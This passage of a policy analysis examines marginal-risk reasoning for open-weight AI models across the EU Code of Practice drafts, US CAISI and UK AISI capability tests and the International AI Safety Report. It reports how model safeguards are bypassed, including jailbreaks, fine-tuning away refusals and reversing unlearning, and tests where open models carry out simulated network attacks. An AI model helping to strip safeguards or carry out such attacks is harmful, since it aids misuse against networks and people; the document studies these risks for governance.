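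The Code's four specified risks do not include the clearest marginal harm in the Kapoor paper, sexual images of real people made without their consent, so developers only have to consider it when they look for further risks. Many of the image generators used to make these images are also probably far below the Act's compute threshold. The strictest part of the Code therefore largely misses a harm for which there was strong evidence that open models add risk, while covering bioweapons, for which that evidence was thin.

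### The relief for open-source models

Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them for companies that build on them and for the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this duty does not apply to open-source models that meet the Act's licence conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy.

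The Act's relief for open-source models is narrow and has little to do with danger. Someone who can download and inspect a model needs less documentation from its developer, so it makes sense to require less. But openness doesn't make a cyberattack less likely, which is a good reason for the relief to end once a model poses systemic risk. According to the Act's recitals, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt such a model.

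The licence condition also means that developers of open-weight and open-source models can have different duties. A developer that publishes weights but forbids some uses may get no relief.

NTIA asked what openness itself adds to a risk, whereas the Act applies the same systemic-risk rules to open and closed models with the same dangerous capabilities. Publishing a model's weights neither triggers those rules nor exempts the model from them. Although this formally treats the two kinds of developer equally, open developers will find several of the duties harder to meet, for the same reasons that Ball and TechFreedom gave when they criticised NIST.

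The rule for people who modify someone else's model is closer to marginal reasoning. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites a recital under which a modifier's duties should extend only to the modification. For example, a company that fine-tunes a published model for medical use doesn't have to answer for everything the original developer did. The rule is harder to apply to someone who removes a model's safeguards, because that takes little effort but could account for most of the danger. The draft leaves the details to later guidance from the AI Office.

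### From the first draft to the last

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code partly for their independence from the industry. They knew the literature on marginal risk. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on technical safeguards, also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the Kapoor paper, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, not of any of the three groups on systemic risk.

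The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the think tank CSIS. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported that the measures were to be proportionate to a developer's size and to how it distributes its model, for example by open-sourcing it. The drafters received 354 responses to their survey on the draft.

The next version, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), had the most explicit marginal-risk test of the whole process. It proposed that outside experts assess some models before release. A developer would need outside experts for a given risk if it couldn't show that its model posed no "additional risk beyond that of" systemic-risk models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself.

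The proposed test used existing models as the baseline and required the developer to provide the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues leaned against putting that burden on developers. The test didn't require existing models to be safe, so a developer could have avoided outside scrutiny of its own model by pointing to a rival's dangerous one. Williams and colleagues would later describe the same weakness in company policies.

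The drafters limited this somewhat by defining what counts as a "similar" model. Two models are similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risks, given how the developers trained them, what they can do, what safeguards they have and how people will use them. An open-weight copy of a closed model would probably not count as similar, because its safeguards are much easier to remove.

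Elsewhere, comparisons also affected how closely a developer had to examine a model. A developer could write a less detailed report on a model that was well behind the state of the art and substantially similar to models already available. It could also collect less evidence where there was little doubt about "how much risk a given model adds". In both cases, the developer still had to keep the model's risk at an acceptable level.

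The second draft also summarises the feedback received, mostly attributing it only to "providers" or "other stakeholders". Providers objected that outside assessment had too few qualified assessors, could be onerous and unnecessary, and might turn into a system of official approval before release. Other stakeholders wanted sufficient, mandatory outside testing. The test of additional risk was a compromise that required outside assessment only for models that might introduce new risk. A developer could also disagree with the assessors and go ahead, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

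Providers also disliked having to publish their safety reports, so the drafters let them remove sensitive commercial information. The drafters don't record any separate demands from open-source groups, but they made several allowances for open models. For example, developers of open models have no user logs, so they could monitor misuse by watching public forums and known malware instead.

One proposal for open models was much less realistic. A developer that released a model only as open source and built no products with it would have to use its licence to make others evaluate the model in their own products with the same rigour. A company can require this of a business customer, but it has little chance of enforcing it against thousands of strangers who have downloaded the model.

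By the third draft, on which comments closed on 30 March 2025, the wording had changed. Outside assessment was the default "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Developers were also to take account of "safe originator models", a name that suggests the parent models from which they derive new ones. Under this wording, a comparison with models already on the market would no longer be enough, because a model can add no risk to a dangerous market and still not be safe.

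| Version | When outside assessment before release is unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Second draft | The model adds no risk beyond models on the EU market, and the developer has the expertise to assess it |
| Third draft | The model is "sufficiently safe" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |

(In the second draft and the final Code, a developer that searches properly and finds no qualified assessor can also go ahead without one.)

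The words "marginal" and "counterfactual" do not appear in the final chapter. "Uplift" appears only in "human uplift studies", one of several kinds of test that a developer may choose but is not required to run. "Baseline" appears only in "human baselines", which are the scores that people achieve on a test.

The drafters also removed some of the second draft's material on benefits. That draft encouraged developers to consider the benefits of releasing a model and the benefits they would lose by adding a safeguard. All that remains in the final chapter is a recital favouring precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological danger without making a model worse at medicine. Another recital endorses the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete, in contrast to the Kapoor paper's wait-and-see advice.

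### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The rule works separately for each risk. A model can qualify for biological weapons and fail for cyberattacks. A developer first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. **History.** Either the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
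2. **Visibility.** The developer knows enough about the model, including its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted for the developer's own models, and for others if the developer has everything it would need to assess them in full, including the weights.
3. **No known problem.** There is no other good reason to think that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

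1. **Scenarios.** It looks for ways the new model could cause harm that are materially different from those for the reference, and finds none.
2. **Scores.** It runs light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks relevant to the risk. The new model has to score no higher than the reference on every one of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
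3. **Other differences.** It knows of no difference in design, tools, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about the reference. This approach resembles the proxy comparison in NIST's second draft, except that the European reference also has to be safe, or at least not known to be unsafe.

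If a model passes, its developer doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report's regular six-monthly updates.

The Code's other requirements still apply. The developer has to run its own tests on the model, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a full report, including its reasons for thinking the model passes. So the rule reduces outside scrutiny but doesn't permit any release the Code would otherwise prohibit.

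If the reference model later loses its status, for example because it proves more dangerous than previously thought, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. This is a sensible safeguard for a closed model, but thousands of people may have downloaded an open model's weights before the late evaluation takes place.

### An open-weight case

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model in late 2026. The model scores 60 on a biology benchmark and 47 on a cyber benchmark. The company considers three possible references, with invented scores:

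| Possible reference | Biology | Cyber | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own open-weight model from spring 2025 | 61 | 38 | Valid reference; the new model passes for biology but not for cyber |
| The company's own closed model, fully assessed in early 2026 | 66 | 52 | Valid reference; the new model fails for both |
| A rival's open-weight model from 2026, never assessed under the Code | 70 | 55 | Not a valid reference |

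The model from spring 2025 is old enough to serve as the comparison without an assessment, and the company knows it well. It is also open, so attackers can remove its safeguards as easily as the new model's. The new model scores one point lower on biology and passes, provided that nothing else about it is riskier. It might fail despite the lower score if, for example, it could also operate laboratory software. It scores nine points higher on cyber, which is a significant margin.

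The closed model scores higher than the new one on both tests, so a comparison of scores alone would favour the release. But the closed model runs behind filters, and the company can block abusive accounts. Neither protection would apply to the new model once its weights are public. Samwald and colleagues list a model's release strategy, and how easily an attacker can remove its guardrails, among the sources of systemic risk. The company would have to show that losing those protections makes no material difference, and for a capable model it probably couldn't.

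So independent evaluators have to test the new model for cyber risk, but not for biological risk. The company also has to give outside researchers access for their cyber work after release, which is easy here because publishing the weights is one way to do so. It probably has to publish a summary of its report too, though the drafters did not specify what happens when a model passes for some risks and fails for others.

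NIST's method leads to a different result because it compares the new model with the tools attackers already have. Those include the rival's model, which is stronger at cyber tasks and which anyone can download. The new model therefore adds little, and the company could reasonably report a low marginal risk. Under the Code, the rival's model doesn't count, and the outside evaluation goes ahead. If the evaluators find that the new model gives novices real help to break into computer systems, the company has to deal with that finding even though the novices could have got the same help elsewhere.

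A developer might later use the new model as the reference for its successor. The Code doesn't clearly require developers to go back to the original model each time, so a series of negligible increases in risk could add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned about marginal risk. The risk from each model would still have to be acceptable in itself, which restricts the total increase if the developer has set its limits well.

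### Whether a rival's riskier release can justify one's own

The "similarly safe or safer" rule mostly prevents a company from citing a reckless competitor, because a new model has to pass a full assessment before anyone can use it as a reference. This addresses much of Williams and colleagues' objections to comparisons between competitors.

As an exception, models released before July 2025 can serve as references although nobody has assessed them under the Code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Until then, a new model could get lighter treatment because it resembles an older one whose developer hasn't yet had to show that it meets the rules.

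The visibility condition makes this exception less useful for rivals' models. A company can't examine a competitor's closed model closely enough to meet the condition. It can download an open model, but it can't tell from the weights how the developer trained the model, and it would have to widen its safety margin to allow for that.

The Code's rule on theft gives much more weight to what rivals have already released. Developers must protect unpublished weights from theft, including by insiders, unless the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing from stealing a model when a better one is free, which is a marginal-risk argument with open models as the baseline. The free model doesn't have to be safe, so if a rival publishes a powerful and dangerous model, every developer with a weaker one can stop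 following the Code's security measures.

The exemption is reasonable as far as misuse of stolen weights goes, but the comparison it requires is vague. The "similarly safe" rule compares models risk by risk, whereas the exemption refers only to "capabilities". A model could be worse than an open rival at most things but better at designing proteins, so a thief interested in biology would gain something from stealing it. The exemption shouldn't apply to such a model on any sensible reading, though the text doesn't quite settle the question.

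The most important decision is whether a model's risk is acceptable, because a developer that follows the Code can release the model only if it is. For each of the four main risks, the developer has to define tiers of capability and say how it will use them to judge the model. These tiers are absolute, so a model that can find and exploit serious flaws without help reaches the same tier regardless of how many rival models can do the same.

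Developers choose the tiers themselves, though. The second draft called for tiers on a scale comparable across companies, where possible, but the final chapter does not. Developers may also add risk estimates to the tiers, and they must estimate the probability and severity of harm "stemming from the model". That phrase is ambiguous in the same way as NIST's first draft, since it could cover every attack that uses the model or only the harm that the model adds. A company that wanted to rely on a rival's release would probably base its argument on this phrase.

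### What the Code asks of open developers

The most important requirement for open weights is absolute rather than relative. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. A refusal that a few harmful training examples can undo would count for very little in a model with public weights. The developer could still publish the weights if the model is harmless enough without safeguards. Otherwise it would need methods that survive tampering, which the *International AI Safety Report* had called immature six months earlier.

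Some of the Code's other remedies depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a risk proves unacceptable, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a developer that has released the weights can at most take down its own copy. The drafters dealt with this partly by asking for safety margins that account for later capability gains and safeguard failures. They also suggested holding back the weights at first so that the developer can learn from a closed release.

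The Code comes closest to comparing open and closed release in the report that developers send to the AI Office. A developer has to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out everything it can do. For a closed model, the first figure roughly describes the risk from API access, and the second roughly describes the risk from a skilled attacker who has the weights. The difference would be a fair first estimate of the risk that publishing the weights adds. The Code doesn't call for this estimate, but the AI Office could make it, and over time it would have the figures for most of the leading models whose developers signed the Code.

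The AI Office has only recently been able to act on such information. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers don't have to sign the Code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign could try to argue from marginal risk directly, since the Act neither requires nor excludes that argument. It would have to persuade the Commission that a risk can be "specific to" high-impact capabilities in general and still not count against a model that adds little to that risk.

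## Government tests of open models and the 2026 international report

A developer that argues from marginal risk has to know what attackers can already do with existing models. From 2025 on, government institutes in Britain and the United States gathered some evidence on this by testing leading open-weight models against closed ones. They found that the best open models were several months behind in the areas they tested. The institutes measured capability and did not try to estimate how much harm any release would add. The *International AI Safety Report* also tracked the gap between open and closed models, and its February 2026 edition was more guarded about marginal risk than the previous year's.

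### UK AISI's advice in 2025

Several strong open-weight reasoning models came out in the summer of 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until that year, then reviewed the available ways to limit the risks of such models. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* covers eleven techniques, two of which the institute's researchers thought especially important.

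One defence is to filter harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In an experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found this over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Attackers can undo current fine-tuning defences in minutes with a few dozen examples. Filtering reduces the risk an open release adds, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't give it knowledge it never had. But it isn't a complete defence, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone feeds it through a search tool, as Tse and colleagues point out.

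The other technique is an audit with full access to the weights, in which auditors fine-tune the model as an attacker might and measure the worst it can do. This is a good way to estimate what attackers could get from an open model, but a marginal analysis also subtracts what they can already get elsewhere, and UK AISI did not recommend that step. Its other suggestions included releasing a model in stages and keeping the weights of high-risk systems private, neither of which depends on what rivals have released.

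OpenAI had run a test of this kind on gpt-oss, with baselines. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

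The release therefore appeared to add no risk relative to one baseline and little relative to the other. The comparison with o3 is less useful because o3 stayed under OpenAI's control, so an attacker who couldn't get past its safeguards would gain nothing from its higher score.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government compared models by country of origin. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models from China, whose developers had become important providers of open weights. The first results came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

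The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get the models to ignore their safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

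These results can help a company decide whether to build on DeepSeek, but they are much less useful for assessing open release. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, so the comparison mixes nationality with openness. The jailbreaking figures matter mainly for casual misuse, since a skilled attacker can train the refusals out of any open model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

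In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model an improvement on the previous open-weight frontier. The cyber scores are more mixed:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
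| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |

On CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 8.3 points above the best earlier open model. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, it scored 9.5 points below gpt-oss and no higher than DeepSeek V3.1. Measured against NIST's baseline, which is the tools attackers already have, the model might add some risk for the kind of attack CVE-Bench tests and none for the kind Cybench tests. Saying only that it advanced the open frontier leaves out this difference.

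CAISI also looked at how many people used Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Low demand reduces harm from accidents and casual misuse, but it does less to limit harm from a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

By the spring of 2026, CAISI was also reporting its results as a lag behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek reported that it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and kept some of them private. The choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by about half a year, which is a good reason not to leave the evidence on marginal risk entirely to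 developers. DeepSeek had a commercial interest in making its model look strong, while a developer trying to show that a release adds little risk would be tempted to make its model look weak.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam statistics that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving it is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>). CAISI fitted these values to the test results and converted the capabilities to a scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

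DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5 (3 to the power 2.3). GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

The scale gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a model could shorten its lag by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to a hacker. On the only cyber benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% (estimated from a subset of the tasks), Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

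### UK AISI's cyber study of July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. UK AISI chose to study V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Z.AI, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little cyber experience, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 suited people with three to ten, and eight required an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well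 as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

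UK AISI concluded that recent open models lag the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The cyber range results for GLM-5.2 fit this estimate better than those for V4 Pro. UK AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had few ranges. A model can also stall on a range because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

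UK AISI estimated V4 Pro's lag at five months on narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated it at eight months across five domains. Both figures can be right because lags differ between subjects. UK AISI warned against using its results to draw inferences about other capabilities, so the range of four to seven months is not an estimate for biological weapons.

UK AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers retried a few times. They made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

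Their cost figures matter for marginal risk even where capability is equal. A full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could pay for about 71 V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. Those runs might all stall at the same step, but for tasks the model can do, the lower price allows many more attempts. NIST's cyber appendix treats extra attempts as added risk, but a capability lag measured in months doesn't account for them.

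### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to inform a decision about the weights. Moonshot AI then published them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

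Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. In one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack. Four closed models had done this in earlier tests, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. (The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.)

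Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 on average. On ExploitBench, the American models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than the others because its hosting setup limited the testing and the score came from ExploitBench alone.

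For these tests, the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards that the American models have in their public versions. That is the right way to measure maximum capability, but for marginal risk it is more useful to compare Kimi K3 without its safeguards to the closed models with theirs on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### From a lag to an estimate of added risk

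The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that scores about as well. UK AISI uses it mainly to warn defenders that they have roughly that long to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities may be available without the same safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

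The lag can shrink while the gap in capability grows, because the lag depends on how fast closed models were improving at the time. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four to seven months old, but in April, two months before it came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever seen. UK AISI said its result could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. If they need a year, the lag will turn out to have been much longer than the July figure suggests.

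Two models with the same benchmark score can also add very different amounts of risk when their developers release the weights. In the table below, a developer can keep a new model closed or release its weights. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attacks a year if the model stays closed | Attacks a year if the weights are public | Added by publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed safeguards work; no similar open model | 102 | 120 | 18 |
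| Closed safeguards are weak; no similar open model | 115 | 120 | 5 |
| Closed safeguards work; a similar open model is already available | 118 | 120 | 2 |

With working safeguards and no open rival, publishing the weights adds 18 attacks a year. If a similar open model is already available, publishing adds only two, because attackers already have most of the capability. On this reasoning, GLM-5.2 reduced the added risk of Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 reduces the added risk of the next release. But the number of attacks is high in all of these cases once a capable model is out, and the increase in the last row is small only because an earlier release had already raised the total.

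The difference between the first two rows depends on how well closed safeguards work, and the evidence is discouraging. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November supplement to the international report, found that attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of major new models about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A closed provider can block an account after a few suspicious failures, so a real attacker may get fewer than ten tries, but no provider can monitor or limit attempts on an open-weight model that attackers run themselves.

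Marginal risk also depends on timing. Suppose a new open model would add $120 million a year in damage, but another developer would publish an equivalent one four months later anyway. The first release then adds only the damage from those four months, about $40 million in total. This gives a developer with close rivals a strong argument for releasing its model. But the argument depends on a rival really releasing an equivalent, and that rival may be making the same argument.

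### The November 2025 update

The *Second Key Update*, by Bengio and colleagues, is about technical safeguards and risk management. It has about a page on open weights, and its main text does not use the term "marginal risk". The update addresses which safeguards work rather than how to decide on a release, so the omission is not a rejection of marginal-risk reasoning.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that open models were now less than a year behind leading closed ones and that the gap had narrowed. It called the techniques for reducing open-model risks "immature". One of them, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but other people can reverse this by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the training data looked more robust, but it suits some dangers better than others. Developers can leave out material on weapons without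 losing much, but the coding skill that helps a hacker is also much of what customers pay for.

The update also has stronger evidence of actual harm than the cyber tests do. Modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Kapoor paper had identified added risk from open image models in early 2024. Nearly two years later, this was still the clearest case of added risk, and the public bodies' frontier tests don't cover such models.

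### The 2026 edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition of the international report in February. Its chapter on open-weight models opens with five key points. Marginal risk is part of the last, after points on the removal of safeguards, the permanence of release and the narrowing gap between open and closed models. The January 2025 edition had reported a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The 2026 edition calls this "one approach" and adds that it is "complex in practice".

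The 2026 international report also redefines marginal risk as the extent to which a release counterfactually increases risk to society "beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies". This removes the ambiguity between the previous edition's two definitions, but brings the baseline closer to NIST's, because a closed release of the same model is no longer an obvious comparison.

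The 2026 chapter still warns that small increases in risk can add up, but it omits the remedy that accompanied this warning in 2025, which was that someone must set a tolerable level of risk before using marginal comparisons. The report's discussion of risk management fairly says that setting such levels remains difficult and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

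The report replaces the condition with a firmer statement about testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody should publish a model's weights before assessing the risks, because the harm could be catastrophic. They say developers should use the established methods for testing closed models and also test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to remove its protections. This advice is surprisingly direct for a report that makes no specific policy recommendations. It applies whatever the baseline is, so a developer couldn't skip the tests because a similar model is already available.

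The writers say the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this passage in their framework for frontier models, but they leave out the condition about capability and write only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. That condition matters a lot in their framework because frontier models are the most likely to fail it.

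A box in the chapter discusses the theft of closed models, which are attractive targets because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones. The most sophisticated attackers might get past the defences of current data centres, but as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights. The report doesn't connect theft with marginal risk, although theft would raise the baseline risk of a closed release. Even so, a thief might keep the model private, whereas an open release makes it available to everyone.

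The 2026 international report now has a chapter on societal resilience, which it defines as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and organisations can keep offline backups to recover from a cyberattack without paying a ransom. These measures work against any model, including those whose weights are already public, and they lower the added risk of future releases.

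Evidence that defences work against AI-related harm is sparse. The report cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A developer that counts on better defences to keep its model's marginal risk low is therefore relying on protection that nobody has properly tested, and the model's weights will still be in circulation if the defences fail.

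The 2026 report differs from the January 2025 report mostly in emphasis. The earlier report already said that safeguards could be removed and that release was permanent. The 2026 report puts these two points first, supports them with better evidence, and now treats marginal risk as an optional method with known problems.

### How officials talked about open weights in 2026

None of the British or American accounts of these tests uses the term "marginal risk". UK AISI, much like the government in 2023, argued that release is permanent, writing that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also acknowledged real benefits, including for its own safety research, but did not say how officials should weigh them against the risk when a similar model is already available.

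UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses external data to put the gap between open and frontier models at four to eight months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said in June 2026 that the gap might be only five to seven months. The concern was that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5. This forecast is about the total capability available to attackers, whichever company releases the model.

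India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, emphasised benefits in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, calling "responsible openness" of AI models essential and linking it to fair access to computing power and data. Tse and colleagues report that China's standards committee TC260 has recommended that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses. They also report that the UN's scientific panel on AI called for shared, standardised risk thresholds in its preliminary report.

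In November 2026, Tse and colleagues gave marginal risk a much more definite role in a framework written by a safety organisation and a developer, not a government. The framework would set the level of scrutiny by comparing a model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level needs standardised evaluations. A model well below them needs only "lighter-touch measures", such as simplified evaluation and industry self-governance.

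Kimi K3 shows the difficulty with deciding how much scrutiny a model gets by comparing it with the best closed models. In July 2026 it was well behind them in cyber capability, so its developer could have claimed the lightest treatment, although the model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. A year earlier, the same model would have been far ahead of everything else and faced the heaviest scrutiny. Its ability to attack a poorly defended business doesn't depend on how good the best closed model is.

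The framework would also suspend the release of any model that crossed an absolute limit, or "red line", regardless of the frontier. Tse and colleagues say that the thresholds may need to be lower for open models than for closed ones. They also propose that developers check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed how much risk is acceptable. With those limits in place, the comparison with closed models mainly affects how thoroughly a developer tests a model for danger. This matters because a simplified evaluation is more likely to miss a model that has crossed a red line.
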